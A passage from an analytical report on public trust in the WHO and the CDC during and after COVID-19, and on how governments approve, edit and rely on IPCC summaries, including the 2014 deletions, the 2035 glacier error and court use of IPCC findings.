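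The study's design also has deeper problems. Difference-in-differences works best when researchers follow the same places over time, but this study mostly surveyed different countries before and after. Although it drew on 44,775 interviews, it compared only 40 countries, which differ in many ways besides their infection rates. It measured severity over all of 2020, so for some respondents it counted infections that happened months after their interviews. And even if people in hard-hit countries lost confidence in the WHO, the model can't separate anger at the WHO's advice from the effects of hostile news coverage or of politicians looking for someone to blame.

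### Scientists and national health agencies

People generally trusted scientists and their own country's health agencies more than the WHO, though the gap was often small. *In the COVID-19 pandemic, who did we trust?* reports trust ratings from eight countries and territories on a scale of 1 to 10. The average was 7.83 for health experts, 7.30 for national health organisations and 6.97 for global ones. Politicians were rated lowest in all eight places. Hong Kong was the only place where people trusted global health organisations slightly more than their own.

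Americans rated the WHO's performance lower than that of their own public health officials. In Pew's survey of spring 2020, 72% thought that public health officials such as those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were doing at least a good job, compared with 46% for the WHO. Republicans and Democrats differed by 34 points on the WHO but by only seven on the officials.

Neither that agreement about the CDC nor the high ratings lasted. Melchinger, Omer and colleagues (2025), in *Change in confidence in public health entities among US adults between 2020–2024*, ran four surveys, each with a new sample of 672 to 856 American adults. They counted people who gave an organisation 4 or 5 out of 5.

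| Survey | High confidence in the CDC |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | 82% |
| May 2020 | 68% |
| June 2022 | 56% |
| September 2024 | 60% |

The final rise was too small to rule out chance. Confidence in the National Institutes of Health and in professional medical organisations also fell by about a quarter between February 2020 and June 2022. The paper reports no figures for the WHO, but it shows that American agencies were losing support in the same spring as the WHO, although they had made different decisions and Trump had not threatened to leave them.

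Confidence in scientists held up better. Pew asks whether people trust various groups to act in the public's best interests, and *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* shows that scientists ranked high compared with other groups between 2016 and 2023. People may find it easier to trust scientists in general than any organisation that employs them, because scientists in general don't issue orders or answer to a government.

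The sharpest recent change was in trust in the CDC. *One Year In* (2026), by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, surveyed 2,205 U.S. adults between 19 March and 1 April 2026. Half trusted the CDC's health recommendations, down from 77% a year earlier (Grabenstein, *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*, 2026). Trust fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats and from 77% to 47% among independents, according to the de Beaumont Foundation, but rose from 63% to 67% among Republicans.

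The order of the questions may explain some of that fall. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg Public Policy Center, pointed out that the pollsters had first asked two questions about the Trump administration, which could push people towards partisan answers. Her own centre's poll that March found that about six in ten considered the CDC trustworthy. But such a large reversal among Democrats is hard to explain by question order alone.

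### Why trust moved

The WHO's critics say it lost trust because it made mistakes and people noticed. Guo and colleagues cite a Swiss study of the 2009 influenza pandemic that offers some support for this. A year later, trust had fallen in almost every institution, and especially in the WHO and the drug industry, although no president was then campaigning against the WHO. The WHO's record under the influenza rules may have been to blame, but so may ordinary disappointment, since institutions often gain support at the start of a crisis and lose it as the crisis drags on.

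Taiwan's 22% shows how hard it is to define performance. Taiwan had very few infections in 2020, so Guo and colleagues' pattern would predict high confidence in the WHO there. But Taiwan's exclusion from the WHO and the dispute over its December 2019 email gave people there reasons for distrust unrelated to how many of them fell ill.

The WHO's performance also can't easily explain why Americans divided by party, since Republicans and Democrats had watched the same organisation make the same decisions. Singh, a researcher at Georgetown Law, warned in May 2020 that Trump's attacks would teach his supporters to see the WHO as biased. The YouGov polls fit her warning, since opinion worsened just after he announced the withdrawal, and many people who wanted to leave gave his argument about China as their reason. But other news that week may also have affected opinion, and polls taken before and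 after the announcement can't isolate its effect.

The closest experimental evidence concerns the Paris climate agreement, not the WHO. In early January 2025, the political scientists Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate showed Americans expert projections that the US would probably leave the agreement, would probably stay, or might do either. People who read that it would probably leave supported the agreement less, especially among Republicans. After Trump ordered the withdrawal, Arias and Bassan-Nygate questioned some of the same people again and found that Republican support had dropped by 9.3 points (*When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, Good Authority, 2026).

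Americans' beliefs about climate change itself barely changed. In a parallel experiment in Argentina, people became less supportive of the agreement when they heard that their own government might leave, but news of the American exit made no meaningful difference. Leaders seem to influence mainly their own supporters. If the same holds for the WHO, Trump could have greatly reduced trust in it among Republicans but had little effect on other people.

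Trust in the CDC collapsed among Democrats in 2026, so this kind of loss isn't limited to Republicans or to international bodies. Cues from politicians don't fully explain the drop, because the agency's new leaders also changed its advice on vaccines. Democrats could object to the advice, to the people giving it, or to both.

Yet the parties disagreed about the WHO before Trump turned against it. In the Ipsos poll of March 2020, 86% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans trusted its information. Bayram and Shields (2021) surveyed a representative sample of Americans during the pandemic for *Who Trusts the WHO?* They found that Democrats, liberals and people who favoured international co-operation were more likely than Republicans, conservatives and nationalists to trust the WHO's competence and integrity. This suggests that many people judged the WHO by what they already thought of international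 bodies.

In Pew's 2024 survey, Democrats were 41 percentage points more likely than Republicans to think that the United States benefits from belonging to the WHO. The gap was 36 points for the UN and 30 for NATO, so most of the disagreement about the WHO seems to be part of a general disagreement about international organisations.

But general attitudes usually change slowly. American approval of the UN fell by only three points between 2025 and 2026, from 57% to 54%, according to the Pew Research Center, although Nigerian approval fell by 17 points. Such attitudes can explain why Republicans trusted the WHO less to begin with, but Trump's announcement better explains why its ratings fell within a week. The WHO's performance probably mattered too, but the surveys don't reliably measure how much.

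### Can the WHO persuade people directly?

In April 2022 political scientists tested whether the WHO's name made health information more believable. They showed 2,865 American adults four statements correcting myths about COVID-19, copied from the WHO's website. One group read that the guidance came from "public health officials". The others read that it came from the WHO, with one of three descriptions. The first was neutral. The second added that the WHO employed more than 8,000 leading experts. The third reported concerns that it deferred to China and had been slow to declare an emergency.

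Neither naming the WHO nor describing its experts made a statistically significant difference to how trustworthy people found the guidance. Political independents were an exception, trusting it more when they had read about the WHO's experts than when it came from public health officials. Republicans trusted it about 0.2 points less on a four-point scale when it came from the WHO, whether or not they had read about its experts.

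The researchers found no such penalty among Republicans who had read about the WHO's deference to China. They suggest that these people already considered the WHO political, so they learned nothing new from the criticism. But in that case, these Republicans should have marked the WHO down to a similar degree under all three descriptions. The uneven pattern may be due to chance, a risk whenever researchers divide a sample into many small groups. The researchers call these results suggestive and want others to repeat the experiment.

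The main result is more reliable, but it doesn't show that people ignore the WHO. The study compared the WHO with domestic health officials, not an anonymous source, so the two may have been about equally persuasive. By April 2022 most Americans had also spent two years forming opinions about COVID-19, so a single paragraph probably had less effect than it would have had in January 2020, when few people had formed any.

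### Did trust change what people did?

People who trusted health authorities were more likely to follow their advice. Bayram and Shields found that trust in the CDC was most strongly linked to preventive behaviour in the United States, but that trust in the WHO's competence also mattered. In a survey of 3,369 people in several cultures, trust in national and local health institutions consistently predicted compliance with public health measures, while trust in national political leaders did not.

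These links don't prove that trust caused the behaviour. Someone who fears a disease may both wear a mask and look for an authority to trust. People who already follow the rules may also come to trust whoever wrote them. Most of these surveys also rely on people to report their own behaviour honestly.

Experiments can test cause and effect, but they usually measure what people intend to do rather than what they do. In the 2022 experiment, people were no more willing to get vaccinated or wear a mask when the advice came from the WHO. Matsumura and colleagues found that the WHO's endorsement did make people more willing to take a vaccine, but no more than endorsements from other credible organisations did.

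The WHO may have more influence over which policies people support. In one experiment, people who learned that the WHO advised against closing borders became less supportive of closing them. *Domestic Opposition as Messengers for International Organizations* (Kobayashi and Heinrich, 2025), written by two of the political scientists behind that experiment, argues that such guidance often never reaches the public. Opposition parties can pass it on, but they do so when it suits them, so a government that ignores the WHO may face no political consequences if its rivals don't mention the advice.

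People do not necessarily abandon advice when they stop trusting the organisation that gave it. In the 2026 poll in which only half of Americans trusted the CDC, 96% of Democrats and 85% of Republicans still thought routine childhood vaccines were very or somewhat safe.

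## How do governments approve the IPCC's summaries, and what do they change?

Before the IPCC can publish a summary for policymakers (SPM), government delegates must go through it with the scientists who wrote it and agree on every sentence. The WHO can publish advice without asking governments to agree on the wording. De Pryck (2022) points out in *Governmental Approval* that few other international institutions give their members so much control over what they publish. The process makes some parts of the summaries clearer and more useful to the people who are supposed to act on them, but it also lets governments remove what is awkward for them, mostly from other parts.

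### From outline to draft

The carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide people can emit while keeping warming below a given limit. It exists because global temperature rises roughly in line with all the carbon dioxide people have emitted so far. Scientists set out the idea in several papers in 2009, and it reached the IPCC's summary on physical science in 2013 despite strong opposition.

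Governments begin each IPCC report by agreeing an outline, which lists the chapters and a few points for each to cover. Some delegates try to keep subjects out at this stage. Oil-producing countries, for instance, have opposed the term "fossil fuel". The outline for the 2013 report included a chapter on long-term climate change, and supporters of the carbon budget wrote the concept into that chapter. Reports take years to produce. Governments agreed the outline of a special report on cities in 2024 and are due to approve the report's summary in March 2027, according to the IPCC.

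The authors then draft the chapters without governments present. Under an older version of the IPCC's rules, reproduced by the National Academies, authors were to identify rival views with significant scientific support. Outside experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments alone review the third, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023).

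Authors also learn from governments' written comments which sentences will meet objections. They may tone a passage down in advance, or keep it and prepare to defend it. *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea of a carbon budget moved through the IPCC, reports that those who worked on the budget had learned from comments and rumours that some governments disliked it. They therefore took care to support each sentence in the chapter.

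### Line by line

Delegates met to approve the summary in September 2013. These sessions usually last about a week. The draft appears on a large screen, and the scientists who wrote the section under discussion sit on the podium beside the chair. They explain each sentence and the evidence for it. Delegates ask questions and propose new wording, and the scientists say whether each proposal fits the chapter.

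If a few governments can't agree, the chair may send them to a *huddle*, an informal talk with the authors at the back of the hall or in a corridor. A bigger dispute goes to a *contact group*, which meets in its own room and can last for days. Two delegates chair it, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and both are supposed to stay neutral. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes how delegates sometimes photograph a proposed wording and send it home for instructions. Any agreed wording goes back to the full session, where other delegates can still reject it.

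China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were among the countries that opposed the carbon budget. Critics complained that a figure linking temperature to carbon dioxide drew all the attention to that gas and ignored other greenhouse gases. Delegates reportedly approved this part of the summary last. By then the text on cumulative emissions had grown from 145 words in the draft sent to governments to 275, according to *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016). The figure stayed in the approved summary. The text gives one limit for carbon dioxide alone and a lower one that allows for other gases, which at least partly answers the objection.

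When no wording satisfies everyone, the IPCC's rules allow it to record the disagreement, for example in a footnote. Governments dislike being singled out and usually ask to have their reservations put in the minutes instead. At a session in Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia objected to text that the authors and other delegates had worked out in a contact group, which no Saudi delegate had attended. Ben Santer, a lead author, lost his temper. Mohammad Al-Sabban, who led the Saudi delegation, told him that his job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". Saudi Arabia withdrew the objection when it faced being the only country in a footnote.

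Delegates can also agree to delete the disputed text, which is often the quickest way to finish when the session is running late on the last night.

Governments approve each sentence without a vote. The chair asks for objections, and the sentence stands if no delegate asks to speak. This gives a single determined government great power to delay approval. It also makes the agreement look broader than it is, because a delegate may stay silent for lack of staff or expertise. Hughes found that 104 of the 177 countries that attended at least one of five sessions on the IPCC's synthesis reports typically sent one person, who could not be in two contact groups at once. In the 2021 and 2022 sessions on the three main reports, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made more than half of the recorded interventions.

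### What protects the science

Delegates approving an IPCC summary can't simply trade one sentence for another, as they could when negotiating a treaty. Whatever they agree must be consistent with the underlying chapters, and the authors judge whether it is. De Pryck writes that changing a statement without the authors' consent would expose the IPCC to "severe criticism". Governments want to be able to say publicly that scientists stand behind the text, which gives the scientists some power over them.

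This protection works quite well against outright falsehood. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia proposed weakening the finding that human activity had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, but "very likely" stayed in the text. Still, authors are under pressure to compromise, and they sometimes give way on how certain a finding is. At another session that year, delegates reportedly persuaded authors to lower the certainty of a statement, and one lead author reportedly walked out, though accounts differ.

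The rule that every sentence in the summary needs support in the chapters protects much less against omission, because the summary doesn't have to include every important finding. The authors can reject a false replacement for a true sentence, but a government can get the true sentence dropped by objecting until the other delegates run out of time.

### Approving a summary and accepting a report

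The IPCC calls this sentence-by-sentence agreement on the SPM *approval*. Governments only *accept* the full report, which can run to well over a thousand pages. Acceptance means they agree that the report gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced account of the subject, but they have not debated its wording. A finding that delegates delete from the summary can therefore remain in the report.

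Material cut from the summary will have far fewer readers in the full report. IPCC participants told Hughes that the people who read a whole chapter are mostly reviewers, students and other scientists in the field. Ministers and journalists use the summary. The approval session can also affect the full report, because the rules let authors change a chapter after acceptance to make it consistent with the approved summary.

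A government can approve a summary without endorsing everything in it. The United States approved the summary of the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, then asked for the record to note that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings.

### What went missing in 2014

The best-known deletions came in April 2014, when delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary on cutting emissions. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. Under the existing treaty, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, only a fixed list of developed countries had to cut their emissions. Many of those countries wanted to replace the list, while several large developing countries wanted to keep it.

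Graphs in the draft summary grouped countries by income and showed how fast emissions had grown in the upper-middle-income group, which included China and Brazil. Governments had already argued about such comparisons in their written comments, which Hughes examined. One government objected to a statement that developed countries "bear much of the causal responsibility", because developing countries had produced 48% of all emissions between 1850 and 2010. China complained that the draft concentrated on 2000 to 2010 and neglected older emissions and population.

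Governments can make those complaints without disputing the data. Emissions are measurable, but science can't determine whether to group countries by income, by region or by their place on a list drawn up in the 1990s, or whether to start counting in 1850 or 2000. Each choice makes some countries look more responsible. The governments that objected to income groups said they feared negotiators would use the summary in the talks on a new agreement.

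A contact group met over three days but failed to agree. The delegates then deleted the relevant paragraphs and graphs. Hughes counts four deleted figures, while Mach and colleagues count three, with ten panels in total. Some of the authors were angry enough to publish the deleted figures in *Science*. Removing one disputed grouping might have been reasonable if the delegates had replaced it with a better one, but they left policymakers with less information about whose emissions were growing.

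The section on international co-operation did even worse, shrinking from 677 words to 233. The draft had noted that the Kyoto Protocol did not directly regulate the emissions of developing countries, which had grown rapidly. A government asked the authors to delete that phrase. They were also asked to make clear that emissions had grown rapidly in developing countries as a group, not in each one, which was a fair correction. The approved summary states only that the protocol offers lessons about matters such as participation and environmental effectiveness, without saying what they are.

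Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped to draft the section, complained to the IPCC's leaders in a letter, which he published. He wrote that delegates meeting in small groups behind closed doors had worked to "suppress text that might jeopardize their negotiating stances in international negotiations". Stavins wasn't a neutral witness, since he had lost most of his section, but those who objected to the income groups had given much the same reason.

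Authors can sometimes stop a deletion. John Broome, an Oxford philosopher, helped write the synthesis report that the IPCC completed later in 2014. Delegates nearly cut a paragraph on climate justice. By Broome's account, which De Pryck quotes, the authors threatened to resign, and this "made the delegates suddenly more cooperative". The next day, go-betweens carried proposals between the two camps until both sides agreed on a text.

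Broome's story is the clearest sign that the authors' power comes from being able to withhold their names, since they can't outvote governments. They can't threaten to do this over every sentence, and the threat would do little good if governments preferred to have no report at all.

The outcome also depends on who takes part and how well the chair manages them. The 2014 summary on climate impacts included a box on Article 2 of the UN climate convention, which commits governments to preventing dangerous interference with the climate. After a long argument, delegates approved the box, which had grown from 445 words to 593. A few months later, delegates deleted a box on the same article from the synthesis report.

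### Counting the changes

To measure how approval usually changes the summaries, Mach and colleagues compared the drafts sent to governments with the approved versions of all eight summaries from the IPCC's fourth and fifth rounds of reports, published in 2007 and 2013–14. Every summary got longer, by between 17% and 53%.

Mach and colleagues then examined one summary in detail, the 2014 text on climate impacts, and found 886 changes. The summary's authors had made 598 of these, about two-thirds, before the approval session, mostly in response to written comments. The other 288 came during the session. The researchers recorded two purposes for most changes, such as making a sentence clearer or adding an example.

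| Purpose | Share of purposes before the session | Share of purposes during the session |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Comprehensiveness | 8% | 15% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |

The written review therefore did more to tidy up the science, and delegates in the room pushed harder for examples and for points that mattered to policy. Christopher Field, one of the researchers, called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*

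Field had also co-chaired the group that produced the summary on impacts, so he and his colleagues were partly assessing their own work. They knew why people had asked for each change, while an outsider would have had to guess. But they also had reason to see the result favourably, and their categories are ambiguous, since a delegate who asks for a different "emphasis" may want to correct an unbalanced sentence or to play down an unwelcome finding.

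For each summary, researchers divided the number of words deleted by the number added. The ratio was 0.12 for the summary on impacts, or about one word deleted for every eight added, and 0.33 for the 2014 summary on cutting emissions, or one for every three. The 2014 summary still grew by 27% overall, so its total word count does not show that its section on international co-operation lost two-thirds of its length.

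*Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on the experience of a lead author of the IPCC's health chapter, suggests that repeated criticism leads authors to avoid clear statements. Mach and colleagues also tested whether approval makes the summaries harder to read, and the results were mixed. Half of the summaries became easier to read on a standard formula based on word and sentence length, and most linked their ideas more explicitly after approval. Almost all used more abstract language than comparable professionally edited summaries, such as the World Bank's.

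### Do authors favour their own governments?

Most changes come from the authors' responses to written comments, so it matters whose comments they accept. Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue in a working paper, *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, that academics are more willing to accept comments from the government of the country where they work.

Researchers collected all 4,954 comments that governments had submitted on the draft of the 2022 summary on cutting emissions. They excluded purely editorial comments, comments from the European Union as a body, and comments that covered several points or passages, which left 3,646. Research assistants then compared the drafts to see whether the IPCC authors had changed the text in response to each comment. The IPCC authors had done so for 31% of the comments, and 8% of the comments led to a deletion.

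Every passage in the summary cites the chapters it draws on, so Crippa and Bayer could identify the authors responsible for it. For example, the United States asked why solar panels had a smaller share of the electricity market than wind turbines even though the world had about the same capacity of each. The passage drew on two chapters with 24 authors, three of whom (12.5%) worked at American universities. The IPCC authors added an explanation.

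The obvious difficulty is that rich countries both supply many authors and employ officials who write good comments. Crippa and Bayer dealt with this by estimating a model that, in simplified form, was:

chance of acceptance = *b* × share of authors from the same country + country effect + passage effect

The country effect allows for the possibility that, say, British comments are better than average everywhere, and the passage effect for some passages being easier to change than others. With both included, the analysis tests whether British comments do unusually well on the passages where British academics are unusually numerous.

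A government's comment was more likely to be accepted when more of the authors responsible for the passage worked at universities in that government's country. Each additional percentage point of such authors was associated with an increase of about 0.7 percentage points in the chance of acceptance. If 12% of the authors worked at British universities, for example, a British comment was eight or nine percentage points more likely to succeed than if none did. At the top of the range, where about a third of the authors were academics from the commenting government's country, the predicted chance of acceptance was 63%, compared with 43% where none were. Few governments had so many academics on one passage, and both predictions are above the actual average of 31%, so the 20-point gap is more informative than either figure.

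The evidence on deletions is weaker. The predicted chance of a deletion doubled from 4% to 8% over the same range, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

Crippa and Bayer think that career incentives explain the pattern. Governments award prestigious appointments and decide which areas of research to fund, so academics may gain from pleasing their own government. Direct orders seem an unlikely cause, because authors who worked for ministries, companies and other non-research employers showed no clear favouritism.

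A more innocent explanation is that a government with several experts on a subject may submit better comments on it, because those experts or their colleagues may help write them. The country effect can't remove this advantage, because the advantage varies from passage to passage. Crippa and Bayer allowed for the length, readability and technical vocabulary of each comment, but these are poor measures of whether the comment is right.

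Crippa and Bayer's own experiment adds to the doubt. They asked past IPCC authors to judge invented comments, and randomly varied whether each seemed to come from the respondent's own country or another. Academics didn't favour comments from their own country. Crippa and Bayer reply that authors working on a report decide in teams and can point to the full report to justify a choice, while people answering alone might worry about looking biased. This is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results. With 113 academics, the experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect.

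The study gives good evidence that scientifically strong countries have an extra advantage in the written review, and much weaker evidence that this advantage is a bias. It doesn't cover the approval session, where countries with few authors, such as Saudi Arabia, can have a lot of influence.

### Where approval helps and where it harms

Most of the changes fit the view that approval makes the summaries clearer. This view holds best for findings about the physical climate and its effects, where a delegate who doesn't understand a sentence is a useful test reader. Approval also improved the treatment of some sensitive findings. In the 2013 summary on physical science, the text on observed warming grew by 64%, and the text on the apparent slowdown in warming, which sceptics had emphasised, more than doubled in length.

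A longer summary isn't always clearer, though. In 2022 Saudi Arabia intervened at least seven times to add "unabated" to a summary's sentences about emissions, which would shift attention from burning less fuel to capturing the carbon dioxide. That summary grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval. Hughes suspects that some governments may have wanted a document too long to circulate widely.

The view that approval removes politically awkward content fits fewer sentences, but some of them are among those policymakers most need. It holds best where the text sorts countries into groups, judges an existing treaty or threatens a particular country's main export. *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, a journalist's account in EcoWatch, reports that in 2023 Finland tried to have the summary of the synthesis report name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia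 resisted and the line did not appear.

This may be why the carbon budget stayed in and the income graphs did not. The budget sets a limit for the whole world without dividing it among countries, so each government could accept it and still argue that others should cut their emissions. The graphs indicated more directly which countries those were. Two cases from different sessions can't prove this explanation, but it also fits what happened to the passage on Kyoto.

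If governments had to approve an AI panel's findings in the same way, they might accept a general statement that advanced systems were dangerous. A sentence naming the countries or companies whose systems posed the danger would be much harder to keep, though anyone deciding on a halt would need that information.

Some researchers want the IPCC to draw more attention to its chapters and technical summaries, which governments do not edit line by line. Others would give the most contentious political questions to a separate body outside governments' control. Either change would protect findings like the income graphs from deletion, but governments could then disown them more easily.

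## Did government approval make the IPCC credible?

Defenders of line-by-line approval think it is worth losing a few graphs, because governments can't easily disown what remains. Once delegates have passed a summary, its findings count as facts that every government recognises, according to *Klimawandel* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved the latest report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents". The evidence that approval makes people accept the IPCC's findings is much better for governments than for anyone else, though people sometimes stretch the claim to explain why judges and the public believe the IPCC too.

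### What ownership does to governments

If a delegate lets a sentence pass at an approval session and then disputes it at a climate summit, the others can ask why his government didn't object when it could have held the sentence up on its own. De Pryck writes that participants generally expect approved statements to go unquestioned in other international talks. Some researchers call this a "perceived binding force", though not a legal one.

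The 2018 report on 1.5°C was a hard test of this idea. The United States stated on record that its approval was not an endorsement. Two months later, at the climate summit in Katowice, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to let governments "welcome" the report. According to De Pryck, the four countries worried that others would use it to call for stronger action. The summit instead welcomed the report's "timely completion". The following June, Saudi delegates wanted governments to discuss gaps in the report's evidence.

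None of the four had blocked the summary, so approval didn't stop them from declining to welcome the report. But they couldn't keep its findings out of the negotiations for long. In 2021 all four accepted the Glasgow Climate Pact, which recognises that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires a 45% cut in carbon dioxide emissions between 2010 and 2030. That figure came from the report's summary. The United States had a new president by then, but Saudi Arabia and Russia had the same leaders. In 2023 the first global stocktake also repeated figures from the latest IPCC summary. Many countries with fossil fuel interests had fought to keep the IPCC's conclusions out of the stocktake, according to Climate Analytics (2025), a research group that wants the next reports published early.

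Findings that governments never approved line by line have had similar success, though. A chapter of the 2007 report on cutting emissions gave 25–40% as the range by which developed countries would have to reduce their emissions by 2020 to meet the most ambitious target it considered. The range wasn't in the summary for policymakers, and at the Bali summit that December, delegates could agree only on a footnote giving the page numbers where it appeared. Three years later the parties to the Kyoto Protocol wrote the range out in full in a formal decision, though they might have done so sooner if governments had approved it in the report.

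De Pryck calls approval "undeniably one of the main reasons" for the IPCC's high legitimacy among policymakers. "Undeniably" seems too strong, because much of the support for this view comes from people who run or attend the sessions, and they may overrate a process they have worked on through so many nights.

It is also hard to show how much the IPCC has influenced policy. In De Pryck and Hulme's *Influence* (2022), the sociologists Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist review the dispute. One early study argued that neither the 1992 climate convention nor the Kyoto Protocol would have been possible without the IPCC. It treated the fossil fuel industry's spending on lobby groups that attacked the reports as indirect evidence that the reports mattered. Other researchers reply that too many things besides knowledge affect climate policy to isolate the IPCC's effect. Lidskog and Sundqvist reject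 the claim that each report produced the next treaty. Governments can believe a report and do little about it, so weak policies don't prove that the IPCC lacks credibility.

### What judges rely on

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on what international law requires states to do about climate change. Such opinions aren't binding, but other courts often follow them. The judges had met a group of IPCC authors the previous November to go over the science. The court relied mainly on IPCC reports for the facts, and noted that participants in the case agreed these were the best available science.

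Nearly a hundred states took part in the hearings, including Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United States. Large emitters and oil exporters concentrated on which laws applied to them. In a case it decided in 2024, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had likewise remarked that no participant had challenged the authority of the IPCC's reports.

The ownership theory predicts this, since a government would look foolish denying in court what it had approved in an IPCC session. But lawyers with a weak scientific case and a better legal one would argue about the law anyway.

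The European Court of Human Rights came closer to crediting government approval directly. In April 2024 it ruled against Switzerland in a case brought by an association of older women, who complained that their government was doing too little about climate change. The judges said they gave IPCC reports particular weight because of how the IPCC chooses literature, its process of review and approval, and its procedure for investigating and correcting errors. They didn't say how much approval counted.

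In an earlier case, judges relied on a finding from outside the approved summary. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020, which is the bottom of the range in the 2007 chapter. The court was impressed by how often governments had endorsed the range in later decisions at climate summits. Those decisions were political commitments, and governments had made them knowing what the range was for.

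Judges accept the IPCC's findings on how the climate works, but they have been more careful about turning those findings into duties. To decide which temperature limit the Paris Agreement now set, the ICJ turned to what governments had agreed at later summits. In November 2024 an appeals court in The Hague overturned an order that the oil company Shell cut its emissions by 45%. The court accepted the climate science but couldn't derive from it a percentage that a particular company had to meet.

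### What the public makes of it

Pollsters seldom ask about the IPCC by name, so most of the evidence concerns climate scientists in general. In 2016, 39% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they trusted climate scientists a lot to give full and accurate information about the causes of climate change. The figure was 70% among liberal Democrats and 15% among conservative Republicans. Republican administrations had approved IPCC summaries in 1990 and 2007, but there is little sign in these numbers that their approval reassured Republican voters.

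Outside the United States, trust is usually higher and less partisan. *Gaps in public trust between scientists and climate scientists* (Ghasemi, Cologna and colleagues, 2025) compared 68 countries and found that people tended to trust climate scientists somewhat less than scientists in general, though the gap was mostly small.

Agreement among scientists seems to persuade people a little. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told some of their 10,527 participants in 27 countries that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. People who had underestimated the agreement corrected their estimates and became slightly more likely to believe in climate change and worry about it. Their support for public action did not directly increase. Nobody appears to have tested government approval in the same way, and it could just as easily put people off.

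The effect of government approval on the IPCC's credibility might depend on the country. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and politics at Harvard, uses the term *civic epistemology* for the habits by which a society tests claims before relying on them in public decisions. In her comparison of biotechnology policy, Americans expected rival experts to challenge each other in public, Britons relied more on experienced people with a record of public service, and Germans preferred committees that represented every relevant viewpoint. A closed session that ends in consensus is rather like the German arrangement. People who expect experts to attack one another's evidence may see that consensus as a deal.

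Jean Carlos Hochsprung Miguel and colleagues apply this idea to the IPCC in De Pryck and Hulme and conclude that the panel's legitimacy and credibility depend on national political culture. In Brazil, for example, the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen interviewed scientists and officials and found that some suspected the IPCC of reflecting the priorities of rich countries, even though Brazilians took part in it. Line-by-line approval gives Brazil's delegates a veto over sentences in the summary, but it doesn't change who ran the models or wrote most of the papers.

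This kind of research is good at explaining differences after the fact but less good at predicting them, because "political culture" can cover almost anything about a country. Americans also share a political culture, yet they disagree with one another about climate scientists more than many countries disagree with each other.

### The glacier that would vanish by 2035

The IPCC's worst embarrassment came from a paragraph that governments had never debated. In 2007, the IPCC claimed in its 938-page report on climate impacts that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. Many of these glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt that fast.

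The authors had taken the date from a 2005 report by WWF, an environmental charity, which had relied on a 1999 magazine article about an Indian glaciologist's views. Someone may also have transposed the digits of 2350, the year by which a 1996 Russian study projected that the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink by four-fifths.

Reviewers had noticed the passage before publication. The Japanese government asked how certain the claim was, but the authors let it stand. In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper that found no sign of such rapid melting, and Pachauri dismissed it as "voodoo science". Two months later the IPCC admitted that its estimate was "poorly substantiated" and expressed regret.

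The claim had not appeared in the summary for policymakers. Supporters of approval can argue that if it had, India's delegates would have challenged it during approval, and they may be right. But that would mean approval protects only a few dozen pages, and readers have to trust the authors and reviewers for the other nine hundred.

In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. A committee under Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University, reported in August. It judged the assessment process successful overall, but found that authors had not always followed the rules on unpublished sources and that some had expressed high confidence in statements that had little evidence. It also wanted governments to submit written comments on the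 summaries before the approval session, to relieve the pressure on the last few days.

Over the next two years the IPCC adopted a procedure for correcting errors, a conflict-of-interest policy, clearer guidance on uncertainty and on sources outside scientific journals, and an executive committee to act between sessions. Shapiro's group had suggested putting outsiders on that committee, but the IPCC did not. It limited future chairs to a single term, but Pachauri, who was already in his second, stayed until 2015. The error procedure was one of the things that later impressed the judges in the Swiss case.

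It is difficult to tell how much the episode hurt public trust in the IPCC. In an American survey, the share of people who trusted scientists as a source of information about global warming fell from over 80% in 2008 to 74%, but the interviews ended in early January 2010, before the IPCC admitted the mistake. Of the two controversies, the more likely cause of the drop was the emails stolen from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, which critics had been quoting that winter as proof of misconduct.

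A BBC poll in February 2010 found that a quarter of British adults didn't think the climate was warming, up from 15% in November. Of those who had heard stories about flaws in the science, 73% said the stories had not changed their view of the risks. But people are poor judges of what has changed their minds, and Britain's unusually cold winter may also have affected their views.

After the mistakes in the IPCC's assessment came to light, India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, said his country could not depend on the IPCC alone, and promoted a network of Indian research institutes that would make its own assessments. In the United States, several states and industry groups asked the courts to strike down the Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, partly because the agency had relied on the IPCC. A federal appeals court refused in 2012.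 It called the mistakes isolated, in an assessment that drew on about 18,000 peer-reviewed studies, and said the agency did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom" whenever it faced a scientific question. The agency itself revoked the finding in February 2026.

### What else could explain the IPCC's standing?

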